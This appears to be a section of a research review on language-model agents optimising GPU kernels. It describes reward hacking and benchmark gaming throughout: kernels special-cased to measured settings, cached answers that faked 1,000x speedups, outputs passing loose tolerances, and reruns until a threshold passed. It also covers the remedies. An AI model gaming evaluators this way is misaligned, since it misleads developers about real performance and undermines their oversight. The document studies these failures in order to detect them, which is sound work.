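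### Reading the code of 53 winners

Gallego's audit, from August 2026, covered searches by Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on two suites of GPU tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. No prompt told the models to cheat. Each search hill-climbed for 10 to 15 rounds and received only the results on the search settings. In 53 of the 65 completed searches, the final kernel was at least 5 percent faster than the original on those settings. Sixteen of those 53 kernels did not reach a 5 percent speedup on a setting not used in the search.

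| Grade | Kernels | Example | Speedup on search settings | Speedup on unseen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the benchmark's settings | 9 | A step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong off the benchmark | 2 | A table-lookup calculation | 36.5 | Wrong answer |
| Overfitted | 3 | A fluid simulation | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| Harmless | 2 | A number-theoretic transform | 1.40 | 1.01 |

Most of the kernels tuned to the settings had a fast path for the measured case and a slow general path for everything else. The kernel in the first row really is eight times as fast in the measured case, so a user who needs only that case gets the full benefit. But the speedup does not hold for the task as a whole, because the specification required a kernel that handles every setting.

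The two kernels that gave wrong answers are a different case. In the lookup example, the model had written a second path for another number system but used a wrong constant. The search never ran that path, so the error did not raise the score. GPT-5.5 wrote a path for the same purpose with the right constant, and its kernel was 46 times as fast on the search settings and 27 times as fast on the unseen one.

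The nine tuned kernels and the three overfitted ones all keep their gains on a rerun and lose them on a new setting, so these tests can't separate the two kinds. Reading the code can tell them apart, which matters because they need different remedies. If a model can list the likely settings, as it can with standard cryptographic parameters, it can write a fast path for each, and adding more settings from the same list won't help much. A developer needs settings that the model can't guess. For an overfitted method, the developer needs a wider range of data.

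A text search for branches that test a setting would find the explicit cases but miss the kernel that slowed to a third of its original speed, which contains no such branch. The model had rewritten a shared subroutine to run faster when the kernel used it a few times, but the unseen mode used it fifteen times and ran out of fast storage. A correctness test would also have missed most of the tuned kernels, because eight of the nine gave right answers on the unseen setting while running slower than the original.

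### How sure the grades are

Gallego evaluated each winner once on its unseen setting, using the median of repeated timings. To gauge timing noise, Gallego measured four of the original kernels eight times each. On three tasks the scores varied by 0.1 to 0.6 percent, far below the 5 percent threshold for a win. On the fourth, the number-theoretic transform, they varied by about 10 percent because its runs last a millisecond or less.

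With noise of 10 percent, the best of ten equally fast kernels would look about 15 percent faster than average, so a 5 percent win on that task could easily be luck. The 40 percent gain in the table is probably too large to be luck alone, though luck may have added to it. Gallego also attributes some unseen results just below break-even to timing noise. Those results came from searches that had found almost no gain, so they are not among the sixteen failures.

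The grades are less certain than the timings. A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned the grades under written rules that required it to cite specific code or measurements, and Gallego reviewed them all. A second model graded 21 kernels without seeing the first model's grades. The two models gave the same grade to 15 of the 21, and agreed on whether the kernel was gamed or harmless for 18.

Chance also affects which kernels a search finds. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, the first produced much the same kernel. The second again produced a kernel about 11 percent slower than the original on the unseen setting, but for a different reason. The third found no improvement. With one search for each pair of task and model, the failure rate of 30 percent has a 95 percent interval of roughly 20 to 44 percent, even if the searches are independent.

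The failure rate also leaves out four kernels that passed because the task description had revealed the unseen setting and the model had written a code path for it. Counting them as failures would raise the rate to 38 percent, but some might have passed anyway. Gallego ran new searches on the three affected tasks, with and without the revealing text. Without it, the model no longer wrote code paths for the revealed settings, but eight of nine kernels still passed, compared with seven of nine with it.

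In one pair of searches, GPT-5.5's kernel was 2.31 times as fast as the original on the unseen setting when the text leaked that setting, and 0.68 times as fast when it didn't. On the same task, the other two models instead failed with the leak and passed without it. With one search per condition, ordinary differences between searches could explain all three changes, though Gallego treats GPT-5.5's result as proof that the leak had hidden a failure.

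### False speedups from 1.7 to over 1,000 times

The largest false gains come from flaws in how a test harness runs the program. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a team of coding agents write kernels for parts of large language models. In early runs on one kernel, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000x. The harness reused its inputs between timed runs, and the agents' kernels had begun to store the first answer and return it again. The stored answers were correct, so the kernels passed the correctness check, and rerunning them in the same harness would have reproduced the false speedup.

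The final kernel for that task, without the stored answers, was 93 times as fast as the reference. Luo and colleagues changed every agent's first prompt to include a rule against such shortcuts. If a kernel has a legitimate use for stored results, the agent must report the kernel's speed with and without them.

Gallego doubts that rules in a prompt are enough. The specification for the cryptographic proof task forbade fixing the settings in advance, so the winning kernel read the setting when it ran and branched on it. Neither project compared otherwise identical searches with and without a rule, so it is unclear how much such rules help. A harness that supplies new inputs for every run removes the opportunity.

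A very large speedup can also be legitimate. Luo and colleagues report a 1,101-fold speedup for another of their kernels, which picks the 2,048 most relevant entries from a list. When the list has no more than 2,048 entries, the kernel skips the scoring because the answer must include them all, while the reference program still does the full calculation. The shortcut is valid for any list that short, unlike a stored answer, which is useless once the inputs change.

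Loose correctness tests allow smaller false gains. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) that on four of 60 problems in KernelBench, a popular set of kernel tasks, the permitted error was larger than the correct outputs, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed.

Two of Agarwal and colleagues' own kernels passed the test this way. The task was softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. One kernel wrote only 0.3 percent of the output and scored a speedup of 283. The other applied softmax to short pieces of each row, so the rows added up to 384 instead of 1, and scored 1.741. They investigated the first because its speed was physically impossible, but they believed the second for two days and considered it their best result.

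They now measure errors relative to the size of the correct output, check how much of the output a kernel has written, and test known properties such as the row sums. Any one of these checks would have caught both kernels. Three other speedups claimed in the same project disappeared on clean re-timing and may have been ordinary timing luck. The 1.741 kernel could have passed that re-timing any number of times.

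In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) ran kernel-writing agents on 59 KernelBench problems, allowing 40 attempts per problem, and removed suspicious results before reporting average speedups. Without that filtering, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as high. Not all of the removed results were false, because the filter also rejected solutions that only called existing library functions. Such a solution may be correct and fast, but it doesn't meet the aim of writing a new kernel.

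### A physical limit on speed

A GPU can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data. These two limits set a minimum time for any kernel that does the full task:

minimum time = max(calculations / peak calculation rate, bytes moved / peak memory bandwidth)

Hari and colleagues flag a kernel as suspicious if its measured time is more than 10 percent below this minimum, leaving a margin for timing noise. The check doesn't require anyone to know what form an exploit will take.

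The check would flag the first of the two softmax kernels but not the second. The task has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers, at two bytes each, so reading every number once and writing every result once moves about 6.4 gigabytes. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that their GPU can achieve about 1.5 terabytes per second, which makes the minimum time about 4.3 milliseconds. For the first kernel's speedup of 283 to be genuine, the baseline would have had to take more than 1.2 seconds, which is absurd for a task of this size. For the second kernel's speedup of 1.741, the baseline need only have taken 7.5 milliseconds, which is plausible for a program that reads the data more than once.

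In general, if an honest kernel takes *g* times the minimum, the largest false speedup that escapes the 10 percent rule is

*g* / 0.9

An exploit could make a kernel that takes three times the minimum time appear up to 3.3 times as fast without raising a flag. For a kernel that takes 1.2 times the minimum, the largest false speedup that would go unflagged is 1.33 times. The check is therefore weakest early in a search, when kernels are still slow. Even late in a search, it can't detect a false gain of a few percent unless the kernel already runs close to the limit.

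The minimum runtime is itself an estimate. Hari and colleagues assume that the GPU fetches each piece of data only once, but a real kernel may have to fetch some of it again. The estimate can therefore be lower than any real kernel could achieve, which lets larger false gains pass. The estimate can also be too high. Lower-precision arithmetic runs faster, so a limit based on high precision could flag a legitimate kernel that uses low precision. They therefore based the check on 16-bit arithmetic. If this doubles the calculation rate, it halves the minimum for a task limited by calculation, and false gains twice as large can pass.

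Because of these gaps, Hari and colleagues also had a language model review each kernel, using a description of the work the task should require. Sometimes the task itself is flawed. One KernelBench problem multiplies large matrices and then processes the result so that the output is always zero. A kernel that writes zeros without multiplying anything is correct for every input and runs in far less than the estimated minimum time. Hari and colleagues accept that this is arguably a valid optimization, but they excluded the problem because the result would not show how fast a kernel multiplies matrices.

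### Programs that win by being erratic

Selection favors noisier programs, as described earlier for a single variant, and this advantage resembles both luck and an exploit. Suppose that 20 of 200 variants have 6 percent timing noise and the other 180 have 3 percent, while true speeds have a spread of 1 percent in both groups. One of the 20 noisier variants will have the best timing about 80 percent of the time, even though their group is no faster.

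If the search times the winner again, most of its lead will vanish, so the high score was luck. But the winner's children can inherit the cause of the extra noise, such as irregular multithreading, because it is part of the program. If noise rises from 3 to 6 percent for every variant in the next batch, the winner's apparent speed advantage over the average will rise from 8.7 to 16.7 percent, while its real advantage will fall from 0.87 to about 0.45 percent.

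Whether an erratic program is exploiting its evaluator depends on the scoring rule. It has little advantage if the evaluator averages many runs. But if the evaluator keeps the fastest of ten runs, a program with more variation gets a better score almost every time, and a rerun under the same rule will usually give the same result. The program then scores better because of a flaw in the evaluator, which fits the definition of an exploit even if nobody intended it. Scoring every program on the average of the same number of runs removes most of the advantage.

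That remedy can be wrong for some tasks. If a user can run a program ten times and keep the best answer, as with a program that searches for a good packing from random starts, variation between runs is useful. The evaluator should then score programs on the best of ten runs, because that is how people will use them.

### Rerunning until a threshold is passed

An agent that controls its own measurements can use noise to win reliably. Suppose it must show a 5 percent speedup, each timing has 3 percent noise, and its program is exactly as fast as the incumbent, whose speed is accurately known. One timing has a 4.8 percent chance of passing. If the agent can repeat the timing up to 20 times and stop when it passes, its chance of passing rises to 62 percent, and the speedup it reports when it passes will average about 6 percent.

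That gain disappears when the program is timed again, so it was luck. But the evaluator has a flaw: it lets the agent decide when to stop timing, which will produce more false wins until someone changes the rule. The remedy is for the evaluator to set the number of runs in advance and average them all.

The same false win can happen without any plan to cheat. The agent that preceded KernelSeek, described in *Ask, Don't Equip*, accepted an unchanged kernel because one of 54 measurements passed its threshold. Frequent reruns aren't good evidence of a plan either. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), language-model agents chose which candidates to measure. When the experimenters removed all the noise without telling the agents, the agents still spent 52 to 98 percent of their later measurements on candidates they had already tested successfully, depending on the model and the task format. Reruns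 that repeatedly stop right after a pass would be stronger evidence, especially if the agent reports only the passing result.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A developer who mistakes an exploit for luck will rerun the program and become more confident in a false result. A hundred more timings of the 1.741 softmax kernel would have narrowed the error bar around a speedup that didn't exist. Meanwhile, the search would have kept building on that kernel.

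The opposite mistake can lead a team to discard good programs. Agarwal and colleagues at first gave some reference and candidate programs different random weights, which made three correct kernels appear to have errors of about 140 percent. They also withdrew a real speedup because their timing loop had let the GPU's clock slow down between runs. They found four of their ten measurement errors by running a known-good kernel through the whole evaluation, since any failure of such a kernel is the evaluator's fault.

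Agents make this mistake too. Luo and colleagues saw their agents undo helpful changes after an unrelated bug caused a failure. In Gallego's audit, a developer who treated all sixteen failures as cheating would have rejected two kernels that failed only because no speedup was possible in the unseen setting.

Some programs fail on new cases because of ordinary engineering problems, rather than luck or exploits. In *FASTKERNELS*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) placed sets of winning kernels from five agents into complete AI models, and only 22 of 110 installations ran correctly without changes. Of the kernel removals with an identified cause, 86 percent were due to conflicts with the compiler or crashes on input shapes that the separate kernel tests had never produced. Reruns wouldn't have revealed these problems, and a search for cheating would have missed their cause. They needed engineering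 work and tests inside the full model.

Correctness checks can also be noisy, because two runs of the same model may give slightly different outputs. Oliaro and colleagues therefore ran each unmodified model a second time and measured how much its outputs changed. In most cases, a kernel lost marks only if its outputs differed by more than the 95th percentile of those differences. Without such a baseline, a test could be strict enough to reject a correct kernel or loose enough to accept a wrong one.

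The diagnosis also determines what to do with a program's descendants. The search can keep a program that had a lucky timing and replace its score with a fresh one, but correcting one score isn't enough after an exploit. Hari and colleagues found that once an agent had gamed one attempt, later attempts tended to inherit the exploit, so they labelled original and inherited cases separately. A developer who removes only the current winner may promote another program with the same flaw. It is safer to repair the evaluator, rescore the stored programs, and restart from the last ancestor that passes.
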